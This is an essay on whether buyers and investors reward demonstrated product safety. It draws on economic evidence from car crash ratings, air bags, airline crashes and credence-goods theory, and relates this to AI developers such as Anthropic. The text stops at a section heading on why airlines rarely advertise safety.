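# Do Markets Reward Demonstrated Safety? Evidence from Cars, Aviation, Medical Devices and Cybersecurity, and What It Implies for AI Developers

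## What would count as a market reward for safety?

A market reward for safety is a gain that a firm makes because buyers or investors can see that its product is less likely to hurt someone. Economists have looked for such rewards in cars, air travel, medical devices and computer security, and they disagree. Some find that buyers pay for safety and that firms supply it to make money. Others find that buyers pay too little to cover its cost, or nothing at all, and credit courts, regulators and insurers with most of the safety of today's products.

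AI developers face the same dispute. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* said the company's focus on safety was helping it win over big business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded less sure of the benefit in an interview that Fortune (2026) reported, saying that under heavy commercial pressure "we make it even harder for ourselves" with safety work. Both accounts can be true, since safety work can bring in customers and still cost more than those customers are worth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share-sale filing that it would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow development only if the whole industry did. A firm that expected buyers to reward only some safety measures would behave roughly this way, but Anthropic's position might also reflect how little one firm could achieve by slowing down alone.

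### Four forms of reward

The most obvious reward is a price premium, the extra amount buyers pay for a safer version of an otherwise equal product. A firm can also sell more at the same price.

A study that looks only at prices can miss the reward. Metrick and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Price Versus Quantity*, compared 60 car models from 1994. They measured price as the dealer's markup over cost, so that a car with expensive parts would not appear to earn a premium. Each extra point on a 190-point quality rating was associated with about 3,410 more cars sold. A one-standard-deviation difference in quality was associated with about 30,000 more sales, against median sales of about 75,000, but the markup showed no significant relation to quality. Their explanation is that some buyers can judge quality and others can't, so good and bad producers may charge the same price while informed buyers choose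 the good one. The study shows how a market can reward quality through sales, but because the rating covered nineteen categories of general quality, it leaves open whether safety earns such a reward.

The third form is a higher share price. It reflects investors' estimate of what the safer product will earn or save in later years, so it is not an additional source of income.

The last form is the loss that a firm avoids when its product does not fail. The transport economist Ian Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, sets this out for airlines. Let S be the probability that a flight passes without a crash, e(S) the cost of prevention per flight, and D the cost of a crash to the airline. The expected cost of safety per flight is then

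e(S) + (1 − S) × D.

Prevention gets steadily more expensive as S approaches 1, so this sum falls at first and then rises. It is lowest where one more unit of safety costs as much to produce as it saves in expected damages, or e′(S) = D. An airline below that point would save money by becoming safer, even if no passenger compared airlines. Above that point, more safety costs the airline more than it saves in damages, so the airline gains only if passengers will pay enough for it to cover the difference.

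Savage's D includes the wrecked aircraft, lost staff time, compensation to victims, higher insurance premiums, lost passengers and more expensive capital. The airline pays some of these costs only because the law requires it to, so avoiding a loss counts as a market reward only if buyers or investors would have imposed that loss.

### Reward and punishment

A rise in bookings after an airline improves its pilot training would be a market reward for demonstrated safety. Most studies instead measure punishment for visible failures, such as a fall in bookings after a crash, because crashes and recalls have clear dates and press coverage, while better training usually has neither. Punishment creates different incentives from reward, because a firm that fears it has reason to hide failures as well as prevent them, and a firm with a clean record may earn nothing by becoming safer still.

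Buyers seem to react more strongly to added danger than to added safety. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An investigation of the rationality of consumer valuations of multiple health risks*, questioned over 1,500 shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina, about a hypothetical insecticide and toilet bowl cleaner. Each product was described as causing two types of injury, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles. Parents of young children said they would pay on average $18.09 instead of $10 for an insecticide with neither risk, and $4.22 instead of $2 for a harmless cleaner. When the interviewers raised each risk from 15 to 16, 62% to 77% of respondents, depending on the product and the injuries, refused to buy at any discount. Even where the gap was smallest, those who named a figure wanted about six times as much to accept an added risk as people would pay to remove one of the same size.

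In the same survey, respondents without young children would pay $1.04 to remove the first five injuries of each type, 34 cents for the next five, and $2.41 for the last five. They valued eliminating the risk more than reducing it. This is awkward for firms that make products safer by degrees, and few makers of cars or aircraft can eliminate risk entirely.

### What buyers need before they can pay for safety

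For a market to reward safety, buyers have to be able to tell which product is safer. Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) gives clothes as an example of a search good, whose quality buyers can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality becomes clear in use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Its typical example was repair work. After a repair, the car runs again, but the owner can't tell whether it needed the new part.

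Safety does not fit neatly into these categories. Savage treats air safety as a search good because crash records are public, so even someone who has never flown can look them up. But crashes are rare, and a passenger who lands safely has learned almost nothing about the airline's maintenance. Data on training and maintenance are generally unavailable, and Savage adds that even professionals cannot say exactly how such inputs reduce crashes. For an ordinary buyer, much of what makes a product safe is therefore close to a credence good.

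*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) shows that in markets for credence goods, prices alone can keep expert sellers honest if three conditions hold. The conditions are that customers are alike, that it is much cheaper for one expert to do both diagnosis and treatment, and that either customers can verify what the seller provided or a liability rule protects them from a treatment that is too cheap to work. Every earlier model the paper reviews assumes verification or liability, explicitly or implicitly.

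*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines what happens when buyers have neither, using the example of bad used cars, or "lemons". Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car ought to change hands. But buyers see only the price, p. Owners keep cars whose quality is above p, so the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2. On average, a car on offer is worth 1.5 × p/2 to a buyer, or three quarters of the asking price. Buyers would overpay at any price, so nobody buys anything.

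The same argument about quality applies to safety, and it explains why a firm may not be paid for being careful. Buyers who know only the average safety of an industry will pay only for the average. One firm's improvement raises that average slightly, and the benefit goes mostly to its competitors. Savage notes that airlines have not all fallen to the minimum level of safety, perhaps because passengers can at least recognise a notorious airline.

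Athenarium's *Cars and lemons* quotes a 2004 lecture in which the economist David Autor called full disclosure the inverse of the lemons case: "the good products drive down the price of the bad ones." If the safest firm can prove its record, buyers become suspicious of firms that don't, which gives the next safest firm a reason to prove its own. Third-party assessment, a check by a body independent of the seller, can supply this proof, as crash ratings do for cars.

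Akerlof also lists guarantees, licensing and brand names as remedies. Brand names let a disappointed customer retaliate by buying elsewhere, but this only deters a firm that has something to lose. Orosel (2011) summarises Klein and Leffler's 1981 result that a competitive firm will keep supplying good quality only if its price stays above its average cost of production. Some of any price premium is therefore the profit that makes cutting quality unattractive. Even that profit may not be enough to ensure safety. Savage points out that an airline that skimps on prevention saves money immediately, while the extra crashes may not show in its record for several years.

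Buyers also have to bear the harm. A driver has a selfish reason to pay for a stronger cabin and a much weaker one to pay for a bonnet that is gentler on pedestrians. Economists call harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller external harm, and even perfect information won't make buyers pay to remove it unless they are altruistic. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains of a similar gap in financial disclosure, because the filing describes the risks to shareholders at length and has little on the risks to everyone else. Securities filings exist to inform investors, so the omission is unsurprising, but it means that a share price may leave out most of an external harm until the company can be made to pay for it.

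### Why informed buyers may still get the wrong amount

Even if buyers know exactly how safe each product is and nobody else is at risk, firms may supply too little safety or too much. This is because prices do not show how much quality is worth to the customers who would have bought anyway, as the economist A. Michael Spence explained in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975).

A monopolist is considering a safety improvement that adds c to the cost of each unit. The marginal buyer, who is nearly indifferent about buying, would pay an extra m for it, and the average across all buyers is a. The firm can raise its price by m without losing the marginal buyer, so it earns an extra m − c per unit, while the firm and its customers together gain a − c. The firm therefore rejects an improvement that its customers value at more than its cost when m < c < a, and adds one that they value at less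 than its cost when a < c < m.

With several sellers the marginal buyer is someone close to indifferent between two of them. In Savage's model of a safer and a less safe airline, that passenger's valuation of avoiding a crash, θ, equals the difference in fares divided by the difference in safety:

θ = (p_H − p_L) / (S_H − S_L),

where H marks the safer airline and L the other. Passengers with a higher θ choose the safer one. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, apply the same reasoning to cars. A carmaker gains from a safety improvement only through buyers who might switch. Loyal customers may care a great deal about safety, but if they would buy the car regardless, their concern earns the maker nothing. A regulator who wanted to correct the result would need to know the average valuation, which market prices don't reveal. So proof that buyers reward safety, however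 solid, does not show that they reward it enough.

### How researchers measure the reward

The evidence comes in two broad kinds. Stated preference is what people say they would buy or pay in a survey or hypothetical choice. Revealed preference is what they value, judging by what they actually buy and pay.

Researchers can use a survey to price a product that does not exist, as Viscusi and his colleagues did. Respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, which tends to push those amounts up. Viscusi and his colleagues say they designed their study to test hypotheses, not to estimate what the population would pay, so the $18.09 is better evidence of a pattern than of a price. In a choice experiment, respondents repeatedly choose between products that differ in price and other features, and the researcher infers from their choices what each feature is worth to them. This is closer to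 shopping, but it still draws attention to a safety feature that people might never have noticed in a showroom, so it probably overstates the reward too.

Sales data avoid the problem that people can claim to value safety without paying for it. The formula for θ shows how economists use these data. A buyer who pays more for a known reduction in risk values safety at no less than the price difference divided by the risk difference. But safer products usually differ in other ways too. If a safer car is also quieter and better built, the researcher may credit safety with sales that were due to comfort. Safety itself is also difficult to measure. Liu and colleagues warn that careful drivers may pick highly rated cars, in which case low death rates partly reflect the drivers. Other errors understate the reward for safety. Savage notes that an airline may cut its fares after a crash, which hides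 part of the demand it has lost. Buyers who never heard about a difference in safety cannot respond to it, so flat sales may reflect ignorance rather than indifference.

An event study estimates how a share normally moves with the market, then subtracts that expected movement from the actual movement around the date of an event. The difference is the abnormal return. If the market falls by 1% on the day of a recall, and a share that normally tracks it falls by 5%, the abnormal return is −4%. The method works only for companies with traded shares, and only for news that surprises investors, so it suits crashes much better than slow improvement. The abnormal return also combines all the costs in Savage's D. A drop of 4% may reflect legal and insurance costs more than customers' reaction, so attributing it all to customers will usually overstate their part.

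### A worked example

A hypothetical maker sells 100,000 units a year at a margin of $3,000 each, for a total of $300 million. It can spend $20 million on a safety redesign that leaves the margin per unit unchanged. For simplicity, the example covers only one year.

To recover the $20 million at the old price, the maker has to sell 6,667 more units, a rise of 6.7%. If sales rise by 10%, it takes in an extra $30 million and comes out $10 million ahead. If they rise by 5%, it takes in an extra $15 million and loses $5 million, even though buyers have rewarded the redesign. In that case, a study could correctly report that safety increased sales, but the maker would have made more profit by refusing the redesign.

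The other forms of reward can close the gap. If sales stayed the same, a price premium of $200 per unit would cover the whole cost. A 5% rise in sales would be enough if the redesign also cut the chance of a $100 million failure by five percentage points, which would save $5 million on average.

Now suppose the redesign protects only bystanders, and buyers care only about themselves. The maker spends $20 million and earns nothing from buyers, however many people the redesign saves. Any financial reason to go ahead must come from elsewhere. Liability lets injured people, including bystanders, claim compensation from the maker, although a judgment-proof firm, whose assets are smaller than the damages it could owe, can avoid paying the full amount. Regulation sets a minimum safety standard that every seller must meet, whether or not its customers would pay for it. Insurers can charge a dangerous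 firm a higher premium than a careful one, but insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

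## Do car buyers pay for better crash protection?

Demand for safety is easier for economists to study in cars than in most products. People buy millions of cars, outside organizations publish crash-test results, and a stronger cabin mainly protects the buyer. Yet carmakers believed for decades that "safety doesn't sell", and they usually cited Ford's experience in 1956.

### Ford's 1956 campaign

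Ford launched its 1956 models in September 1955 with safety features it called Lifeguard design. Every car had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that gave way slowly under the driver's chest, and a mirror with a plastic backing to hold broken glass. Seat belts and dashboard padding cost extra. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to about $21.8 million and set aside a third of it for safety. Chevrolet, its main rival, advertised power and racing wins, and pulled ahead over the winter. In late January Ford's managers told their publicists to play safety down, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned it. Many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell," according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, a note on one of the advertisements by The Henry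 Ford, a museum.

The sales figures do not support that conclusion. Factory sales fell that year by 26.6% across the industry and by 25.5% at Ford, whose market share rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. Ford had reason to expect a larger fall, because it had barely restyled its cars while General Motors had given Chevrolet a new look.

The optional equipment is more informative, because buyers had to choose it and pay for it. Ford announced that 45% of its 1956 cars had padding and that one buyer in seven had ordered seat belts. Ronan also gives a lower figure for belts, 11.2% of cars, and does not reconcile the two. Even the lower figure is higher than the share of Ford's customers who ordered tinted glass (6%) or power steering (4%) in its first year on sale, though 25% ordered an automatic transmission in its first year. Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, told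 Congress that the company suddenly needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month. Some customers who wanted belts probably couldn't get them.

Ronan concluded that safety does sell, which goes further than his evidence. Much of that evidence comes from Ford's own press release and from McNamara, who had reason to defend the campaign. A rise of 0.8 points in market share could have many causes, and Ford's share rose by another two points in 1957, after it had gone back to advertising style and performance. Ford also supplied the belts and padding at cost, so their popularity earned it nothing unless they helped to sell cars. Some Ford officials credited the campaign with about 200,000 more sales than expected, but nobody can know how many cars Ford would have sold in 1956 without it. The figures do show that a minority of buyers would pay for crash protection when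 a large company explained it to them. At least six in seven did not buy the belt, though Ford believed that belts in every vehicle could halve road deaths.

The industry's other favourite example was Nash, which fitted seat belts to 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. Those buyers had not asked for belts, and nobody had run a large campaign to explain what belts were for, so the episode is weak evidence of what an informed buyer would pay.

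Two further details in Ronan's account suggest how a market for safety can fail. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote that General Motors executives pressed Ford to stop advertising safety because they thought talk of crashes would put people off cars in general. If they were right, one firm's safety advertising could reduce sales across the industry. In early 1956, Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, also tested 39 brands of seat belt and found that two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards, including belts sold as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. Shoppers could not tell a good belt from a bad one by looking, which is an example of Akerlof's lemons problem. The carmakers' trade association had opposed the common standard that might have solved it.

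### Air bags and the mandate

Carmakers made a similar claim about air bags thirty years later. Some models had them in the mid-1970s, but they remained rare until the federal government acted. A 1984 rule required that, by model year 1990, every new car have either a driver's air bag or a self-fastening seat belt. A 1991 law then required air bags in all new cars and light trucks. *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2012) puts the deadlines between model years 1996 and 1998.

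Chrysler announced in 1988 that it would fit air bags across its range by 1990, citing regulation as the main reason. Ford and General Motors moved more slowly and said customers would not pay the extra cost. But the share of people who told pollsters they would pay $500 more for an air bag rose from 29% to 44% between 1990 and 1992, while Chrysler was advertising air bags heavily. Many makers then fitted air bags well before the law required them to.

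Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, concluded from this period that "the market for air bags worked efficiently". In their account, carmakers offered air bags because buyers would pay for them, and buyers became more willing to pay as they heard from friends and the news about people who had crashed in cars that had air bags. They took this as a reason to doubt the value of safety regulation.

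The first part of the argument is persuasive and fits the early adoption. The next step, to regulation, is harder to accept. From 1990, carmakers could no longer sell new cars with only ordinary seat belts. The legal alternative to an air bag was a self-fastening belt, and people in focus groups strongly preferred the air bag. Buyers may therefore have been paying partly to avoid the self-fastening belt. We can't tell from the sales of those years how many would have bought an air bag if they could have chosen neither device.

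Rohlfs and colleagues used the spread of air bags to estimate what different buyers would pay. In this period no maker sold air bags as an option; a model had none until a certain year, when they became standard. Two used cars of the same model, one built just before the change and one just after, should differ in little except the air bag. The researchers compared the prices of such cars and the number of deaths in them. To check the method, they tested whether a driver's air bag seemed to save passengers too, which would have meant that some other improvement had arrived in the same year. With their full set of controls, they found no such effect.

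A driver's air bag prevented roughly 20 deaths a year per million vehicles. In 1991, it added an estimated $2,020 to $7,840 to the price of a used car, in 2010 dollars. That premium then shrank by between $328 and $1,076 a year, and in some versions of the analysis it fell below zero in the early 2000s. The proposed explanation is that the marginal buyer changed. When few cars had air bags, the price reflected what the keenest buyers would pay. As the supply grew, the price had to fall far enough to attract people who cared less. The decline in the premium therefore traces out the demand curve for air bags.

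Dividing the premium by the reduction in risk, as in Savage's formula, gives the value that a buyer places on preventing one death. If someone pays $2,000 more for a car whose air bag lowers the chance of dying over the car's remaining life by 200 in a million, that value is $10 million. Rohlfs and colleagues estimate it at between $6.6 million and $13 million for the median buyer. These high figures suggest that many people did pay a reasonable price for the protection they were getting. But the buyer at the 25th percentile valued a driver's air bag at between minus $1,146 and plus $386. News reports in 1996 and 1997 that air bags could kill small children and short drivers may explain why some people wanted a discount.

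The largest estimates are the least reliable. The study's two price guides begin in 1993 and 1997, so the premium for 1991 comes from extending a straight line back beyond the data. Averaged over all the years observed, used prices did not jump when a model gained its air bag. The method also assumes that buyers' tastes stayed the same while supply grew, but polls suggest that demand was rising in the early 1990s, and the bad news later in the decade probably reduced it. Buyers seem to have paid about as much for a passenger's air bag as for a driver's, though it saved only about a fifth as many lives, so they were not pricing the risk precisely. Because these are used-car prices, they do not show what Chrysler or anyone else earned from air bags.

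Even so, if Rohlfs and colleagues are right about why the premium shrank, a firm deciding whether to invest in a safety feature can expect to charge a large premium for it only while it is scarce. The last buyers to get the feature are those who don't want it or don't believe in it, and they won't pay extra for it.

### What a good rating does for sales

Since the 1990s, most American evidence has come from crash ratings. The federal government awards cars up to five stars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded non-profit, runs its own tests and grades each result as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It gives its Top Safety Pick award to cars that meet that year's criteria.

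In August 2012 IIHS published the first results of a new test, in which only the outer quarter of the car's front hits a barrier. The Volvo S60 did well, so Cicchino interviewed managers at 206 of the 314 American Volvo dealerships soon afterwards (*Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test*, 2012). Dealers who gave sales figures reported 41% more S60 sales in the week after the announcement than in the week before, and 18% more sales of all Volvos. A year later Cicchino did the same with 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealers (*Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, 2013). Sales of the Subaru Forester, which had done well, rose by 14%, while sales of the Jeep Patriot, which had the lowest rating, fell by 2%. The president of IIHS concluded that "safety sells," the opposite of the lesson Detroit had drawn (IIHS, *Subaru, Volvo dealers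 report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, 2013).

These surveys are weak evidence for a lasting reward. They compare a single week with the week before it, so a customer who bought the car a month early counts as a gain. Dealers supplied the figures to the organisation whose test was under discussion. The Forester's 14% rise is less impressive given that sales of all Subarus rose 11%. IIHS interprets the wider rise as a halo effect, but it could equally be a good week for Subaru. The worst possible grade barely reduced the Patriot's sales in the short run, although they should have fallen noticeably if buyers reacted to danger as strongly as the shoppers in Viscusi's survey.

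A more careful test appeared in December 2025. In *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, Duong and Scott (2025) used registrations of more than five million new vehicles sold in Texas from 2014 to 2019. To separate the award's effect from that of a car's other qualities, they relied on changes IIHS makes to its criteria almost every year. The award required a good result on four of the eight tests throughout the period. The requirements for the other four changed as follows.

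| Minimum result for the award | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small overlap crash, driver's side | Acceptable | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Small overlap crash, passenger's side | None | None | None | None | Acceptable |
| Headlights | None | None | None | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Crash prevention technology | None | Basic | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |

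A car with poor headlights could win in 2017 and lose in 2018 without any change to the car. The award's effect on demand is the coefficient β in

log(sales) = β × award + test results + model effect + city, brand and year effects + error.

The equation holds each car's test results constant, so β measures what the award itself adds.

Duong and Scott estimated β at 0.111, or about 11% more demand for a car with an award, which would raise an average model's market share from 0.60% to 0.66%. As a check, they gave cars imaginary awards based on earlier years' criteria, and these had no significant relation to sales. They also compared cars on either side of the threshold for five federal stars and found a gap of 12% to 14%, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

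The main estimate is also uncertain. Its standard error is 0.056, which gives a 95% confidence interval from almost nothing to about 25%. It comes from one state, and it does not separate buyers' response to the award itself from their response to manufacturers and dealers advertising it. A carmaker benefits from the extra sales either way, but it has to subtract the cost of the advertising. IIHS announces the awards after makers have set their list prices, so makers benefit mostly through higher sales rather than higher prices. Metrick and Zeckhauser found the same pattern for quality in general.

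Whether 11% is enough to justify a redesign depends on the car. Liu and colleagues simulated the national market using sales from 2013 to 2017 and estimated how much profit a car model gains from being recognised as safe, before fixed costs such as redesign. The median gain was about $48 million over a model's first two years on sale. A quarter of models would gain less than $17 million, and another quarter more than $128 million. A $40 million redesign would therefore be profitable for the typical model but lose money on many slower sellers. These figures come from simulations, not company accounts, but they are large enough to make it plausible that carmakers design for the tests to make money.

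### How the design of a rating shapes the reward

A maker earns this money only for safety that improves the car's rating. In the IIHS side test, for example, a barrier hits the car and engineers measure how close the pillar between the doors comes to the centre line of the driver's seat. The structure rates as good if at least 12.5 centimetres remain, but only acceptable at 12.4. The rating therefore gives a maker whose design leaves 12 centimetres a strong reason to add another half a centimetre, but no reason to go further.

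Liu and colleagues found that test results bunch near the thresholds, a sign that carmakers respond in this way. They also found that buyers respond to the award but not to the detailed results behind it. Yet cars with the award vary widely in safety. Their drivers' estimated death rate averaged 7.88 per million vehicles per quarter, against 9.95 for cars without the award, but the safest car's rate was about 5.5. A car that does very well on most measures but badly on one can miss the award, while a less safe car that barely passes every threshold wins it.

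The economists then simulated a market in which buyers saw a continuous score. Buyers switched to safer cars, and driver deaths fell by 7.4%. The drop was 5.2% if manufacturers changed their prices in response, because cars that the score revealed to be less safe became cheaper. When the economists instead kept a simple award but gave it to the cars with the best overall scores, deaths fell by 3.8%, about half of the 7.4% drop.

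In theory, thresholds could still be better than a smooth score, because they give makers just below the line a stronger incentive to improve. Liu and colleagues calculated that the award-winning cars would have to lose nearly a quarter of their safety advantage before weaker incentives cancelled the benefit of better information, which they thought unlikely. A bigger reason for doubt is that the simulation assumes shoppers would use a number to one decimal place as readily as they use a badge.

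A rating also stops being useful when every car passes. By 2019, 98% of the vehicles the government tested had four or five stars, according to *Star safety ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish* (Kulisch, 2019). A maker gains little from a fifth star when nearly all its rivals have at least four. IIHS avoids this by tightening its criteria, so a maker has to keep improving its cars to retain the award.

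Neither organisation's frontal rating accounts for a vehicle's weight. Their frontal tests drive a car into a fixed barrier, which imitates a collision with a car of the same weight, and the government warns buyers not to compare ratings across a difference of more than 250 pounds. Crashing cars of different sizes into each other would cost far more. The ratings can mislead a buyer who wants to know which car is safer on a real road. In 2015 the Chevrolet Spark, at about 2,400 pounds, won the award, and the GMC Yukon XL, at about 5,700, did not. Duong and Scott estimated that the award went with a reduction of about 0.018 percentage points in the chance of a death in a two-vehicle collision, from an average of 0.11%. That is a fall of about 16%, though they mistakenly print it as 160%. A weight advantage of 1,000 pounds over the other vehicle went with a reduction of 0.034 percentage points.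 On those figures, an advantage of about 530 pounds goes with the same reduction as the award.

But the extra weight that protects one driver in a crash endangers the other, an external harm. If everyone buys a heavier car for protection against everyone else's, the fleet gets heavier and nobody gains an advantage. Economists call this the vehicle arms race. Duong and Scott modeled what would happen if ratings gave credit for weight. An extra 1,000 pounds would raise demand for a vehicle by about a further 20%. For every 100 pounds added to the average vehicle on the road, buyers would choose a vehicle about 7 pounds heavier than they otherwise would. Duong and Scott estimated the cost to other road users at $213 million a year, equivalent to about 20 deaths at their value of $10.7 million per life.

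Those last figures are uncertain, because the estimate behind the 7 pounds is not statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. The 20 deaths are also few compared with the 1,850 a year that Liu and colleagues attribute to the difference between an award and a continuous score. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. A rating that included weight would give each buyer more accurate advice, but it would also reward manufacturers for making roads more dangerous for everyone else. Liu and colleagues also left weight out of their continuous score for this reason.

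### How many of the lives saved are due to buyers?

IIHS has tried to count what thirty years of its tests achieved. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, arrived at 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They asked how many more people would have died if the share of cars with a good rating had stayed where it was when each test began. With F for the deaths in a given year, E for the fraction by which a good rating lowers the death rate, and G for the share of rated cars with a good rating, the formula is

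lives saved = F × E × (G now − G at the start) / (1 − E × G now).

For side crashes, they put E at 0.47 for people wearing belts. If 1,000 belted people died in such crashes in a year when G was 90%, up from 10%, the formula would give about 650 lives saved that year.

The total depends heavily on E, and there are reasons to suspect that E is too high. Schumacher and colleagues did not adjust for drivers' age and sex or for vehicle weight, and Liu and colleagues found signs that careful drivers choose award-winning cars. Federal rules on roofs, side protection and stability control also arrived during the same years. The researchers tried to separate out the effects of these rules by comparing only cars that already had certain features, and an earlier version of the total stayed between about 50,000 and 55,000. All three researchers also work for IIHS. On the other hand, their values of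 E are broadly similar to those from earlier studies with better controls, most of them also by IIHS, and they left out improvements to cars that nobody had rated.

If the IIHS total is roughly right, buyers could have contributed to it by choosing better-rated cars from those on sale, or by giving manufacturers a reason to build better ones. Schumacher and colleagues do not separate the two, but the other studies allow a rough estimate of the first. About a third of the models in Liu and colleagues' data had the award, and their drivers' death rate was about a fifth lower. If those models made up a third of sales and the award raises a winner's sales by 11%, it moves only two or three buyers in every hundred into a safer car. Once every car on the road had been replaced, that would prevent about 0.5% of deaths, or some 130 a year out of 25,000. Even at the top of Duong and Scott's confidence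 interval, the figure would be only around 260, while the IIHS total averages about 1,860 a year. The calculation leaves out buyers who acted on individual test grades before or apart from the award, but there would have to be very many of them to explain the difference.

Most of the benefit must therefore have come from redesign. By 2012 about 90% of the cars that IIHS had rated were good in its side test, and by 2022 so many passed the roof test that IIHS dropped it. Manufacturers may have made these changes to win customers, and a typical gain of $48 million per model would be a good reason. They may also have been preparing for federal rules, or protecting themselves against lawsuits and bad publicity. No study here measures how much each motive contributed. Buyers' influence also depended on published tests that they did not pay for. Without those tests, few buyers would have known which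 cars were safer. Insurers spent about $600 million on IIHS and its sister institute over the years.

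## Do airlines and aircraft makers lose business when safety fails?

Airlines can't be crash-tested, so passengers learn about their safety mostly from accidents. The press covers these heavily. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) reproduces a count showing that, over a year in 1988 and 1989, the *New York Times* ran 51 front-page stories about the dangers of commercial jets, or 138 for every thousand deaths, compared with 0.02 for every thousand cancer deaths. Aviation is therefore a good place to test whether bad publicity is enough to make customers punish unsafe firms. But passengers choose flights, airlines choose aircraft, and aircraft makers choose suppliers, so passengers can punish aircraft makers and suppliers only indirectly.

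### Passengers after a crash

Airlines insure themselves against most of the direct costs of a crash, but they can't insure against passengers going elsewhere. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, estimated that loss by comparing an airline's traffic after each fatal accident with the traffic it would normally have had. They found almost no loss from 1960 to 1977, when the US government controlled fares and routes. For 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, after deregulation, the airline lost traffic equal to 10% to 15% of one normal month's. This loss was barely distinguishable from chance, and most of it came in the first two months.

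Investors reacted more clearly. Rose reports that in 62 accidents with passengers on board, the airline's shares averaged an abnormal return of −1.3% on the first trading day and −1.5% over two days. The loss was about $12 million in 1990 dollars, which Borenstein and Zimmerman considered small next to the total social cost of a crash. A rough calculation supports them. At $10.7 million per life, the value Duong and Scott used for road deaths, a crash that kills 100 people costs society over $1 billion. The shareholders' loss, about $30 million in today's money, is around 3% of that.

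The share-price and traffic results do not fit together well. The lost traffic implies over $100 million in lost revenue per crash, also in 1990 dollars. An airline saves little by flying a plane half empty, so most of the lost revenue should have been lost profit, and the shares should have fallen much further. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage 1990) gives lower figures from the same research, $4.5 million for the shares and about $40 million for demand, but the gap is just as wide. Rose adds that the crashes with the largest revenue losses were not the ones with the largest falls in share price. The most likely explanation is that the demand estimate is very imprecise, because there were only 13 crashes.

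Some of the shareholders' loss also has nothing to do with passengers. The economists Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney studied 56 fatal accidents and separated those caused by pilot error from those in which the airline was not at fault. After accidents caused by pilot error, the airline's shares fell by about 2.3% in two days. Higher insurance costs explained a third to a half of that loss. *The Flight from Equity* (1988), a Cato Institute summary of an early version of this work, attributes much of the rest to lost business and goodwill, and concludes that market penalties reinforce government safety rules. This optimistic reading assumes that investors correctly predicted what passengers would do, and the traffic data support it only weakly. Shares fell about half as far when the airline was not at fault, but Rose notes that the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

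A fall in share price may also reflect investors' anxiety or short-term trading rather than lost customers. Kaplanski and Levy (2010), in *Sentiment and stock prices*, found that the whole stock market lost over $60 billion on average after an aviation disaster, although the real economic loss was at most $1 billion. Prices recovered within about two days, which suggests that investors were briefly anxious. An event study can't remove the effect of any extra anxiety about airlines in particular. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, argue that the large swings after accidents reflect the use of airline shares as short-term investments, and that they give managers no direct motive to improve safety.

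A financial penalty may even make an airline less safe. Rose compared 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with higher profits had fewer accidents the following year. A rise of five percentage points in the operating margin was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was strongest for small and medium-sized airlines. If low profits cause accidents, perhaps because airlines short of cash cut training, passengers who leave an unsafe airline could make it more dangerous for those who stay.

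### Do rivals gain?

If passengers moved to safer airlines after a crash, those airlines would be earning a reward for safety, even without advertising it. But frightened passengers might also stop flying. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated the two reactions by looking only at airlines that had not crashed. They measured how far each one's markets overlapped with those of the airline that had, and estimated a relationship of this form:

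abnormal return of a rival = a + b × overlap + error.

Passengers who switch airlines after a crash mostly help the crashed airline's direct competitors, which makes b positive. General fear of flying hurts every airline, whatever its routes, which makes a negative. The researchers found evidence of both. A close competitor may therefore gain from a crash while an airline in another part of the country loses, and a simple average over all rivals would hide both effects.

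Studies differ on how much a crash sends passengers to rival airlines and how much it scares them off flying. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that the eight deadliest accidents after deregulation may have raised demand for other airlines by about 1% for a month, with no change in their share prices. Fear was stronger in Taiwan. Savage cites a study of crashes there between 1981 and 1999, in which the airline that crashed lost about 22% of its monthly demand for two and a half months, and its rivals also lost 5% for a time. An airline that has spent heavily on safety therefore can't count on recovering the money through extra business after a competitor's crash.

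### Why airlines rarely advertise safety

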